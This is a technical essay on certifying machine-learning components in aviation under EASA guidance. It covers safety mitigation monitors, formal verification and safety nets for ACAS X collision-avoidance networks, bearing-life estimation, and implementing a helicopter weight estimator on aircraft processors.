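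The guidance allows unsupervised learning only up to level D. The lack of labels in the training data makes it harder to define the ODD, decide what performance to expect or establish a bound on generalisation. The team still has to label the test set to measure the result, but those labels do not fill the gaps in the earlier evidence.

EASA does not accept learning in service at any level, and the applicant has to confirm that the system cannot do it. Test results apply only to the weights that were tested, so if the weights changed in service, the aircraft would be flying with an unverified model. Two aircraft built with the same component could also come to behave differently. A manufacturer can still collect data in service, train a new version and submit it for approval, but a known weakness may remain in the fleet for months while the applicant repeats the necessary work.

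EASA intends to revisit the limits on criticality as experience grows. That experience will come from level C and D applications, where failures are less severe. It can show whether the process is workable and whether test results predict performance in service, but a very large number of flights will be needed to provide much evidence on whether components can meet the failure rates required at levels A and B.

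### Safety risk mitigation: when the black box does not open

The last part of the framework exists because EASA expects that applicants may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet all the learning assurance and explainability objectives. Once the applicant has defined the other activities, SRM-01 requires it to decide whether the remaining risk needs an additional layer of protection. The applicant considers how fully the evidence covers the objectives, any experience in service, and the system's authority and criticality. If it does need more protection, SRM-02 requires the applicant to put it in place.

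A typical protection is a monitor that checks the component's outputs and, if they look wrong, disconnects the component and hands over to a conventional backup. EASA also suggests letting the user switch the function off. The applicant has to include these protections in the safety assessment and may have to show that they are independent of the learned component. They can make up only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, not for an incomplete safety assessment or poor security.

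There is a serious case that relying on mitigation when some objectives are unmet weakens learning assurance. The definition requires adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and a backup adds nothing to that confidence. EASA sets no minimum share of the objectives that an applicant must meet before relying on mitigation. It says that the strategy should be in proportion to the "residual risk/unknown", but it is difficult to match protection to an unknown. EASA also describes the aim as reducing the probability that the component produces unintended or unexplainable outputs, whereas a monitor only reduces the probability that such outputs affect the aircraft.

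Even if the applicant meets every objective, the machine-learning component will produce some wrong outputs, and the rest of the system has to handle them. Conventional aircraft design similarly requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. From this point of view, mitigation is a normal part of the safety argument, and it would be more worrying if EASA assumed that a model's inner workings could always be understood.

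Whether it works depends heavily on the monitor. Suppose a landing component gives a misleading position on one approach in 1,000, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of these errors. A misleading position then gets through about once in 100,000 approaches. Now suppose a tenth of the errors occur in glare, and the monitor, which uses the same camera, catches none of them. The rate rises to about one in 9,000, roughly eleven times as high, although the monitor still catches 99 per cent of the other errors.

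To determine which of these figures applies, the applicant needs to know how often the component fails, in what conditions, and whether its errors would pass the monitor's checks. Most of that information comes from the ODD, the test data and the robustness tests. Mitigation therefore depends on much of learning assurance and cannot replace it, unless the monitor can establish independently that an output is safe, whatever the component does. A conventional program can do this for some functions, for example by checking a proposed route against a terrain database. It is much harder for a runway position calculated from an image, because a program that could reliably confirm the position would make the learned component almost unnecessary.

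On balance, the mitigation block completes the argument that the system is safe, but it does not show that the learned component meets its objectives. An applicant who relies on it should state which objectives the component has not met and show that the protection covers the errors that could result. The argument is strongest where the aircraft can safely do without the component. If a landing aid disconnects at 300 metres, the pilot can continue by other means or climb away and try again. If it gives a believable but wrong position close to the ground, an off switch is of little use because the pilot has no reason to press it.

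## Collision avoidance and part-life estimation: proving how a network behaves

A learned component is easiest to assure when engineers can say in advance what it should output for every input. Few useful components meet that condition, but a network that compresses an existing table does, because the table already holds the right answers. Aviation researchers have spent years working on such networks for ACAS X, a family of systems that warn of a collision with another aircraft and advise how to avoid it.

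### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS X is the planned successor to TCAS II, the current collision avoidance system, which often gives false alarms. One version, ACAS Xa, tells pilots to climb or descend. Another, ACAS Xu, is for unmanned aircraft and also gives turning advice. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that both use a Markov decision process, a model in which the present state of the two aircraft and the chosen action determine how likely each next state is. A computer uses this model to calculate a score Q(s, a) for every state s and advisory a. In flight, the system looks up the scores for the current state and issues the advisory with the highest score.

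The difficult calculation happens on the ground, but the aircraft has to carry the results. The raw scores take up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned out the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeded 2 GB, and the system would need at least 4 GiB of memory. A current flight management computer from GE Aerospace has 512 MB. To save memory, researchers proposed in 2016 that networks be trained to reproduce the scores and that the aircraft carry the networks instead.

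Much of the published work uses two simplified, open-source versions, HCAS and VCAS. HCAS gives turning advice. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and relative heading, both speeds, the time to the closest approach and the previous advisory. Its five advisories are "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. VCAS gives vertical advice based on the relative altitude, the two vertical speeds, the time to the closest approach and the previous advisory. Its nine advisories include "do not climb" and climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more.

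With so few inputs, the operational design domain (ODD) can be a short list of numerical ranges, and a simple program can check in flight whether an input lies inside them. EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day #2* (2023), from a research project on approving machine learning, presents ACAS Xu as a case in which the complete ODD is known. An error is also clearly defined as a preferred advisory from the network that differs from the table's. The table itself could still give bad advice, so EASA asks applicants to establish the accuracy of the original calculation separately.

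### Proving a property of a two-node network

Formal verification can cover every point in a region because it treats the network as a set of equations. A very small example has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden nodes and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Engineers call the function max(0, ·) a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.

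The quickest method computes the range of each node separately and adds the ranges. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because h₁ and h₂ cannot both be large at once.

A more exact method splits the problem into cases. Each node either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, and once that choice is fixed for every node, the network is a linear formula. If x is positive, h₂ is zero and y = x. If x is negative, h₁ is zero and y = −x. In both cases, y is at most 1, so the property holds for every number in the range. If the property had been that y never exceeds 0.9, the first case would have produced a counterexample such as x = 0.95, which engineers could confirm by running it through the network.

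Every additional node can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLU nodes has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as what held back general-purpose solvers.

Reluplex, a solver from 2017, puts off the splitting. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear equations and inequalities. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver temporarily lets a node's input and output disagree. In the example, a search for a case with y above 1 might begin with x = 0.6 and h₁ = h₂ = 0.6. These values satisfy y = h₁ + h₂, but h₂ should be zero. The solver tries to repair the mismatch. It splits a node into two cases only if repairs don't resolve the mismatch, and many nodes never need splitting.

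### From Reluplex to today's tools

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied the solver to 45 networks from an ACAS Xu prototype. Each had five inputs, 300 hidden nodes in six layers and about 13,000 adjustable numbers, making it roughly ten times the size of the networks that earlier methods could handle. The team checked ten properties, including that the network does not output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The easiest properties took a few minutes per network, while the hardest proof took about two days. Some checks ran out of time, and others ended in a counterexample.

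Verification has become much faster since then. Researchers have compared tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 problems. The ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks, with 186 problems and a total time limit of six hours, or less than two minutes per problem on average.

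The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower bounds on a network's output and splits the problem into pieces wherever the bounds are too loose. In the two-node example, a bound of 2 is too loose, so it would split the range of x at zero and calculate again. Graphics processors can handle many of these pieces at once. The runner-up, vibecheck, combines similar techniques. Its makers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8.

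How far this scales is disputed. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that exact verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. It concludes that the methods are intractable beyond a few thousand neurons and adds that they need full access to the model's weights. The worst-case result is correct, but the size limit is too strict as a general rule. The 2026 benchmarks include image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and one with 138 million. However, the size of the input region matters as much as the size of the network, and these image problems typically concern small changes to individual images, whereas the ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed. An applicant who trained the model should have access to its weights, but this requirement could rule out a proof about a model bought from a supplier.

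A proof also depends on arithmetic. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but computers round, and two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. Ladner and colleagues had to change their rules because of this. A counterexample now counts as a refutation only if it breaks the property with no tolerance when the organisers run it on a fixed software version. If it breaks the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. On an aircraft, a proof with almost no margin may likewise fail on the installed computer. Applicants can prove a slightly stricter property than they need, or use a tool that accounts for rounding, as PyRAT does on ordinary processors.

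The tools can also be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer beforehand, so they detect a false proof only if somebody finds a valid counterexample. This is reasonable for a competition but weak support for an approval, so an applicant would have to qualify the tool or check its proofs independently.

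The competition's new format for writing properties can refer to two networks at once, which could help with the last claim in a learning assurance argument, that the installed model behaves like the tested one. An applicant could use the format to state that the outputs of the trained model and the inference model never differ by more than a set amount, and then try to prove it.

### Describing the conditions of use

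The region that a proof about a learned component covers should come from the ODD. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed a five-step method for defining it. First, a team describes the intended use, including the users, their tasks and scenarios in which the system leaves its designed conditions. Second, it defines the operational domain of the whole system. Third, it divides the system into functions and decides which of them the learned component will perform. Fourth, it sets the ranges and distributions of the component's own parameters. Fifth, it uses these to help select the network's inputs.

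Werner and colleagues include conditions such as weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time in their description of PYCASX, a version of ACAS X compressed with neural networks. MLEAP's description uses only the network's numerical inputs. Christensen and colleagues, who also work at DLR, consider the two descriptions equivalent in the respects that matter and chose the shorter one.

That choice is sound for checking the compression, because the network receives the same numbers in fog as in sunshine. The safety assessment still needs the longer description. A pilot who reacts late may not avoid the intruder even if the advisory matches the table. The intended use also assumes European Class C airspace in which every aircraft broadcasts its position. If an intruder's broadcast is missing or wrong, the network may give an advisory that is right for its inputs but not for the actual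 situation, and nothing in those inputs would reveal the problem.

### Safety nets: storing the network's mistakes

Ten proved properties leave most of the table's answers unchecked. A safety net checks them all and stores corrections. Christensen and colleagues built one for HCAS and one for VCAS in four steps:

1. Train the networks on every point of the table's grid.
2. Run them at every grid point and compare their advisories with the table's.
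3. Store each point where they disagree in a small correction table, together with the right advisory.
4. In flight, round the inputs to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the correction table, use the stored advisory, and otherwise use the network's.

The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, even if the networks are inaccurate, because less accurate networks only make the correction table longer.

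The team used the same points for training, validation and testing. This is acceptable here, though it would normally make the results worthless, because the networks are meant to memorise the set and will never have to process a point outside it. The team compared networks with 2 to 7 hidden layers, 25 to 200 nodes per layer and three kinds of activation function, and trained each combination five times. ReLU networks with three to five layers of about 50 to 100 nodes worked best. Training the networks to pick the best advisory instead of reproducing all the scores also helped.

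| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Hidden layers and nodes | 3 layers of 100 | 5 layers of 100 |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time on a workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |
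| Average time per answer on the workstation's main processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Speed is unlikely to be a problem. ACAS X updates its advice about once a second, so even an aircraft computer a thousand times slower than the workstation would keep up. The main drawback is memory use, and for VCAS almost all of the memory holds corrections. Each correction takes about 280 bytes in the team's format. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB.

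They compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs, which overstates the method's savings because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller than the real systems. HCAS has about 2.2 million grid points and VCAS about 36 million. A plain list of the best advisory at each point, stored in one byte, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. That is less than either safety net takes now, and the list would need no learning assurance because it involves no learning.

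The practical case therefore depends on the full systems, where a plain list may not fit. HCAS, for example, fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. The team estimates that a grid for the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion points per network for ACAS Xu and 130 million for ACAS Xa, the latter 32 times the size of a VCAS grid. If the networks got the same share of points wrong, the corrections would take about 7 GiB in the present format. Even the compact version would need roughly 640 MiB, more than the GE computer has. Better networks or stronger compression might close the gap, but the study does not show this. Christensen and colleagues say that their figures are not size estimates for a certified system.

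The guarantee also covers only the grid points. HCAS spaces its bearings nine degrees apart, so rounding can shift a bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 40,000 feet away, that moves its assumed position about 3,100 feet sideways. The original tables reduce this problem by interpolating, or blending the scores of neighbouring points. A network that has learned only which advisory is best can't do this because it has no scores to blend.

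An earlier design gave a stronger guarantee. According to Christensen and colleagues, Damour and colleagues (2021) divided a simplified ACAS Xu state space into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to prove, for as many boxes as possible, that the network agreed with the table throughout the box. The safety net stored the rest. The networks agreed with the table in about 95 per cent of cases, and the corrections took as little as 39 kB, but the networks took 122 MB or more. The proof covered only a single time to closest approach and one pair of speeds. The later study covered more situations, but only at individual points.

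Christensen and colleagues match their method to many of EASA's objectives. The most important is the bound on the generalisation gap (LM-04), which EASA admits is hard to provide for large networks. The gap is exactly zero at the grid points. Their claim that the same sweep also shows stability (LM-12) is less convincing. Near the border between two advisories, a slight change in bearing can shift the rounded point and turn "weak left" into "weak right". Agreement with the table does not prevent this, and the network must reproduce any abrupt changes in the table.

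To meet the implementation objectives, engineers should repeat the sweep on the aircraft's computer, because different rounding could change a close decision. At the workstation's speed, checking all 36 million VCAS points would take less than half an hour.

Safety nets need a reference answer for every grid point and a grid small enough to check in full. Adding two speeds with 20 values each would make the HCAS grid 400 times as large. A camera image has far too many possible values for any grid, and no table of right answers exists for it.

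Even where the method works, EASA's initial bar on level A and B items could rule it out, because a wrong advisory might steer an aircraft towards the intruder. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023), of the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, proposed restricting networks by complexity instead. He would allow simple networks up to level A if they have a small number of well-defined numerical inputs. The applicant would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. This seems the better rule for table compression, since the evidence can be stronger than for many less critical components, but it does not answer EASA's point that nobody has much operating experience with such systems.

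### Estimating the life of a bearing

Most learned components are not trained to reproduce an existing table. EASA and Collins Aerospace studied one such component in a joint project, ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), which reported in April 2023. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground.

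Kirov and Rollini (2024) released the network in *Benchmark* as a test problem for verification tools. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters along the whole input. The competition uses three versions, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. The inputs are condition indicators (measures of wear calculated from sensor data) over a window of time. Engineers learn a bearing's true remaining life only when it fails, and two bearings with the same readings may fail at different times. The data therefore contain examples of right answers but no complete reference.

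Without a reference, the project had to express what a sensible estimator should do in general terms. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, turned such requirements into mathematical properties. For a network f and a chosen disturbance δ and tolerance ε, stability means

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε whenever x′ differs from x by at most δ.

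Monotonicity means that if an indicator shows damage growing steadily over the time window, the estimate of the bearing's remaining life should not go up, because bearing damage does not reverse.

Existing tools could not efficiently check either property for every possible input, so Kirov and colleagues replaced each global property with a set of local ones, each covering a small region around a point in the test data. They combined two methods to check these local properties. Abstract interpretation calculates safe bounds on the output, like the bound of 2 in the two-node example, and proves the property if the bounds are tight enough. Simulation searches for a counterexample. A region remains undecided if the bounds are too loose for a proof and the search finds no counterexample.

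They report that the results confirm the approach is applicable. EASA went somewhat further and concluded that formal methods can help show stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for several of its key objectives. The project also used statistical methods to check data quality. EASA named scalability as the main unsolved problem, especially for models with many inputs.

The step from global to local properties is the weakest part of the argument. If each of 400 inputs may move by 1 per cent of its range in either direction, the region around one test point fills less than 10⁻⁶⁷⁹ of the input space. This figure exaggerates the problem because real readings occupy only a tiny part of that space, but nobody can say exactly which part. The proofs therefore depend on the test data being representative, just as ordinary test results do. Kirov and colleagues left for future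 work the question of how well the local properties stand in for the global ones.

Proving these properties also does little to show that the estimates are accurate. A network that always output "1,000 hours" would be stable, and its estimate would never rise as damage grew, but only data from real bearings could show that it was useless. The proofs are still valuable because they can rule out particular kinds of bad behaviour that average accuracy does not reveal, such as an estimate that jumps by hundreds of hours because of sensor noise.

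The two cases can support the same objectives to very different degrees.

| What the applicant has to show | Safety net for a table | Bearing-life network |
|---|---|---|
| A bound on the generalisation gap (LM-04) | Zero at the grid points | Formal proofs give no direct bound on accuracy; a statistical one is necessary |
| Performance (LM-09) | An exact count of the network's errors | An estimate from test data |
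| Each requirement (LM-10) | Comparison with the table at every grid point | Proofs of requirements such as monotonicity, near test points |
| Stability (LM-12) | Agreement with the table, including any abrupt changes in it | Proofs for small disturbances of test inputs |
| Robustness (LM-13) | All extremes within the grid, plus range checks for inputs outside it | Proofs for larger or more unusual disturbances |

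Proofs of stability are more useful if they give engineers a margin, because a proof for one arbitrary value of δ does not show how close the network is to failing. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used the verification tool Marabou on networks that detect faults in satellites, and measured how far an input could move before the network's behaviour became unstable. Engineers can compare that distance with the noise they expect from the sensors.

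Another option is to choose a model whose behavior is easier to prove. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes an engine-life estimator built from rules and simple formulas. A solver could encode the estimator exactly, and properties such as bounded output and monotonicity hold under stated conditions. Nobody has run a solver on it yet, so the advantage is still theoretical.

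### Properties that nobody thought to state

The main objection to formal verification is that it proves only the properties somebody wrote down. A proof that a network reacts properly to an intruder straight ahead does not show how it reacts to one approaching from behind. Structural coverage eases this problem in conventional software but helps very little with a network. In the fuzzy-tree study, for example, one property limits the estimated damage at the end of an engine's life but does not cover a failure that the model does not register.

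The objection mostly fails where a complete reference exists. "Agree with the table" is a single property that specifies the required advisory at every grid point, so checking it would reveal any other advisory at those points. It would not reveal unwanted behaviour between the points or mistakes in the table.

Checking broad properties can also reveal problems that the people who wrote them did not foresee. Cofer reports that researchers used Marabou to check a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. They confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but they also found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Finding this problem required someone to check whether the aircraft always turned away, but not to guess beforehand that this particular situation was dangerous.

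A property can describe what happens when an aircraft follows the network's advice, rather than the network's output itself. For HCAS and VCAS, researchers have calculated every position the two aircraft could reach if one of them follows the advice, and checked whether they could come too close. This covers long sequences of advisories that nobody listed. The result is only as reliable as its assumptions about how quickly the pilot responds and how the intruder moves, but engineers can review those assumptions much more easily than they can review weights.

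Limits on how fast the output changes offer some protection against unforeseen behaviour, and Cofer includes them among the available tools. Suppose a proof shows that an estimate changes by at most 5 hours for each unit of change in the input, and every operating input lies within 2 units of a tested point. The estimate can then differ by at most 10 hours from the estimate at that point, whatever the network does internally. Engineers can place test points that densely when there are three or four inputs but not when there are 400, so the argument is strongest for the networks that are already easiest to assure.

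Designers can use the system's architecture to deal with behavior that proofs don't cover. Collins Aerospace demonstrated a learned collision-avoidance planner alongside a conventional backup. A separate program predicted the paths of both aircraft and decided which plan to use, and the trials included a deliberately defective network. Part-life estimates are harder to check, because a simple calculation can show that a proposed path leads too close to another aircraft, but not that a bearing has 300 hours left instead of 500. Operators instead limit what depends on the estimate. According to the fuzzy-tree study, they can get credit for this kind of health monitoring only in maintenance tasks that do not affect safety.

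## A helicopter weight estimator: from trained model to aircraft computer

A helicopter has no on-board sensor for its own weight, so the figure used today is a deliberately pessimistic sum of the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload. Engineers at Airbus Helicopters have instead trained a neural network to estimate the weight from flight data during takeoff. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) describe how they moved the network onto two aircraft processors. Their work tests in practice the last claim in a learning assurance argument, that the installed model behaves like the one that passed the tests.

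### What the estimate is for

With a better weight estimate, an advanced terrain warning system could predict more accurately whether the helicopter can climb over the ground ahead. Maintenance staff could also calculate the remaining life of mechanical parts from the weight the helicopter actually carried, instead of assuming a heavy load and retiring parts early.

For terrain warnings, underestimating the weight is the dangerous error, because a heavier helicopter climbs less well. The pessimistic sum is meant to overestimate the weight, whereas a network that minimises its average error will probably underestimate it about half the time. A designer who replaces the sum with a network may therefore have to add a safety margin to the network's estimate.

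The team assumed that the safety assessment would assign the estimator to level C, the highest level EASA initially accepts for supervised learning. A real assessment could assign it a higher level if, for example, a low estimate could suppress a warning the crew relied on.

### Data from ordinary flights

To train the network, engineers need flight data paired with the helicopter's true weight. *Method for Training at Least One Artificial Intelligence Model* (2024), an Airbus patent, describes how to collect it during ordinary missions. The system records flight data and calculates a reference weight from figures such as the empty weight, the fuel on board and the payload that a user has entered. It stores the two together as a training example if at least one of three consistency tests succeeds. One test compares the calculated weight with an estimate from landing-gear sensors, on helicopters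 that have them. Another only checks that the user has entered the necessary information.

That last test does not show that the entry is right. If crews declared on average 50 kg less than they carried, the network would learn to estimate 50 kg too low and still score well against labels from the same source.

*Towards Learning Assurance for In-Flight Machine Learning-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Mechouche, Fabre and Valot, 2026) covers the first half of EASA's W-shaped process. For the data objectives, it relies on recordings from Airbus's worldwide fleet and the patented method of cleaning them. For the operational design domain (ODD), it uses functional principal component analysis, which treats each recording as a set of curves, finds the few curve shapes that account for most of the variation, and describes the recording by how much of each shape it contains. Engineers can then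 set simple limits on those amounts. This should catch a recording whose readings are each within range but form an unusual combination, which separate limits on speed and altitude would miss.

The requirements objectives fared worst. According to Valot and colleagues, the companion paper did not detail the requirements for the system and its learned component, so they had to write them before they could implement the model. By then the companion paper had already reported the model's performance. EASA's plan objective (DA-01) is meant to discourage writing requirements after the results are known.

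Monitoring in service is also incomplete. The component marks its output as invalid when the inputs break the ODD's rules, but the team left a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs to future work. That detector would use unsupervised learning, which the planned aviation standard ED-324 does not yet cover.

### The model and its accuracy

The network takes 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart. That makes 350 numbers covering about 12 seconds, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The network is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. The central calculation at step t is

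c_t = f_t × c_{t−1} + i_t × g_t.

Here c is the memory and g is new content, which the network computes from the current readings and its previous output. The gates f and i lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old memory to keep and how much new content to add. The network processes the recording once forward and once backward, and a final layer turns the results into a single estimate of the helicopter's weight.

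No formula gives the right weight for a particular input, so the team set statistical requirements. The mean absolute error had to be below 3 per cent of the maximum takeoff weight, and the network achieved 1.9 per cent on 2,110 test samples. For a helicopter with a maximum takeoff weight of five tonnes, that is an average error of 95 kg, roughly the weight of one passenger with luggage. The estimates also had to account for at least 80 per cent of the variation in weight, measured by R², and achieved 84.9 per cent.

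The team used bootstrapping to support a claim about new flights. A program draws from the test errors at random, allowing repeats, to form 10,000 simulated test sets, and the spread of their averages indicates how much the result might be due to chance. At 99 per cent confidence, the average error stayed below 2 per cent. This calculation assumes that the test samples are independent and typical of flights in service. A hundred takeoffs by one helicopter on the same route would add much less information than a hundred by different operators.

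A model with a low average error can also make large individual errors. An earlier version of the estimator appears in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* by Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025). Its average error was 0.053 on the model's output scale, but its largest was 0.55. Its estimates were slightly low overall. The acceptance limit for a single error was 1.0. If the scale runs from 0 for an empty helicopter to 1 for a fully loaded one, as it does in the 2026 version, that limit allows any error within the scale. A terrain warning system would need a much stricter limit.

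The 2026 requirements for stability and robustness are narrower than EASA's because they deal with computer arithmetic. A change in the last digit of every input must change the output by less than 0.001, and no intermediate value may overflow. Meeting these requirements is useful for the implementation, but it does not show how the estimate behaves with a noisy sensor or in gusty wind.

### What a model description must contain

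A model in a training program such as Keras or PyTorch includes things an aircraft doesn't need, such as the loss function. ED-324 therefore places a model description between training and implementation. This description has to specify every operation, the order in which data pass from one operation to the next, and the final weights.

How precisely it must do so depends on how closely the inference model has to match the trained one. The 2025 study by Valot and colleagues distinguishes four levels of detail, each adding to the one before.

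| Level | What the description fixes | What can still differ without it |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical formulas | The function itself |
| SL1 | Number formats and what happens on overflow | The result of 127 + 1 when an 8-bit format stops at 127 |
| SL2 | The order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations for functions such as exponentials | Rounding in long sums |
| SL3 | How the processor executes each operation, including its rounding rule | Rounding inside combined instructions |

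The mathematical formula is not enough because computer arithmetic breaks the rule that the order of addition doesn't matter. A single-precision number occupies 32 bits and keeps 24 binary digits of accuracy. Near 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. Consider the same sum in two orders:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

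In the second line, the bracket equals exactly −99,999,999. The computer can't store that number, so it rounds to the nearest number it can store, −100,000,000, and the 1 is lost. Both programs implement the formula correctly.

A network adds up thousands of products, and a compiler may rearrange the sums to compute them faster. This normally changes the result very little because the values are of similar size. But in a network that chooses between options, a difference in the last digit can reverse a close decision.

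### Exact and approximate reproduction

Semantics preservation means that the inference model keeps the properties that engineers verified in the trained model. The strictest way to show this is exact reproduction, in which both models give bit-for-bit identical outputs on every input compared. The earlier test results for those inputs then apply to the inference model without further argument.

The alternative is to allow a small difference between the outputs of the trained model and the inference model, and show that the inference model still meets its performance requirements. For example, if the trained model's mean absolute error is 0.053 and no output changes by more than 0.017, the inference model's mean absolute error can't exceed 0.070, which was the limit for the earlier estimator. The engineers calculate the largest allowable difference for each performance measure and adopt the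 smallest of these. For the earlier estimator it was 0.008, from the requirement on R².

They then ran the model in different number formats on 4,288 samples and compared its outputs with the original's.

| Number format | Largest change in output | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 0.0000006 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point, on a server and on an aircraft processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
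| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16, a shortened 32-bit format | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

Even the worst format changed the output by less than the model's typical error. It failed because the trained model's R² was 0.841, only slightly above the minimum of 0.83. The margin therefore depends as much on how close the trained model already was to its limits as on the quality of the implementation.

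The formula that gives 0.008 overstates the margin, though. It uses the model's bias, which is the average error after overestimates and underestimates cancel. In the worst case, rounding could push every overestimate up and every underestimate down, so the errors wouldn't cancel and the formula should use the mean absolute error instead. With the published figures, that reduces the margin to about 0.003. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic still passes easily, but 16-bit floating point is right at the limit.

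Unlike the accuracy tests, a check for approximate reproduction does not require the true weight, because engineers compare two models with each other. They can therefore generate as many inputs as they like, including rare combinations that no helicopter in the fleet has recorded. Valot and colleagues suggest that the test set alone, which EASA's guidance uses at this stage, may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for checking an implementation.

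### From exported file to aircraft processor

In 2026, the team chose exact reproduction. They exported the frozen model to ONNX, a widely used file format for neural networks, and a short program extracted the weights. The calculation took more manual work. In the 2025 study, the engineers had rebuilt the network by hand in Scade, a design tool for safety-critical software, because none of the open-source code generators they considered could handle an LSTM. They used Scade again for the new version. Scade's code generator is already qualified for aviation use, so they did not have to test the generated C code line by line, but they did have to inspect the Scade design against the ONNX file.

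A standard LSTM computes its gates with an exponential function, which is slow, and the original model used ReLU functions, which have no upper limit. The engineers also replaced both with a clamp, which returns 0 for anything below 0 and 1 for anything above 1. Each step can then add at most 1 to the memory, so the memory can't exceed 25 after 25 steps. They checked the ranges throughout the network with interval bound propagation, the quick method that gave the loose bound of 2 in the two-node example. Loose bounds are acceptable here as long as they fit within the number format.

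However, the clamp changes the model's outputs, and Valot and colleagues accept that the model may need further training. Whether or not it is trained further, the altered model has to go back to the learning stage for verification. The exact comparison is meaningful only if the reference is the model with clamps.

The hardware was an NXP T1042 processor at 900 MHz and a Texas Instruments TMS570 at 300 MHz. The team tried nine combinations of processor, compiler, settings and number format, and eight reproduced the reference outputs exactly on the test set. The ninth used a "fused" instruction, which multiplies and adds in one operation. For example, to compute 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 in three-digit decimal arithmetic, ordinary instructions round the product from 1.5129 to 1.51 and then subtract, which gives 0. A fused instruction rounds only at the end, which gives 0.0029.

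The fused result is more accurate, so requiring exact reproduction can rule out a numerically better implementation. The remedy was a compiler option that turns off fused instructions. Exact matches for the 16-bit integer versions are possible only if the reference model also used integer arithmetic, since converting a model to 16-bit integers changed its outputs in the earlier measurements.

Using 16-bit integers halved the memory for the model. It also gave the fastest result, on the NXP processor with an optimising compiler. The model had to finish within a millisecond, and the team concluded that its speed was not a problem. They doubted that the saving justified the extra work of scaling the integers correctly, at least when the weights fit in the processor's fast cache memory.

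These are measured times, but certification requires a bound on the worst-case time, including delays from the cache and from other processor cores. The network's calculation has a fixed number of steps, which makes this bound easier to find. A doctoral thesis at ISAE-SUPAERO, a French aerospace university, offers a formal method for counting a network's memory accesses and cache misses, as a step towards calculating the worst-case time without running the program.

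The model's weights are stored in a separate data file with a checksum, which the computer verifies at start-up. A manufacturer can retrain the model and replace the file without changing the program, provided the total size of the new weights stays within a preset limit. This saves a lot of software work, but the manufacturer must still produce the learning evidence again, because a file with a valid checksum can contain a bad model.

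### Exchange formats, graphics processors and SONNX

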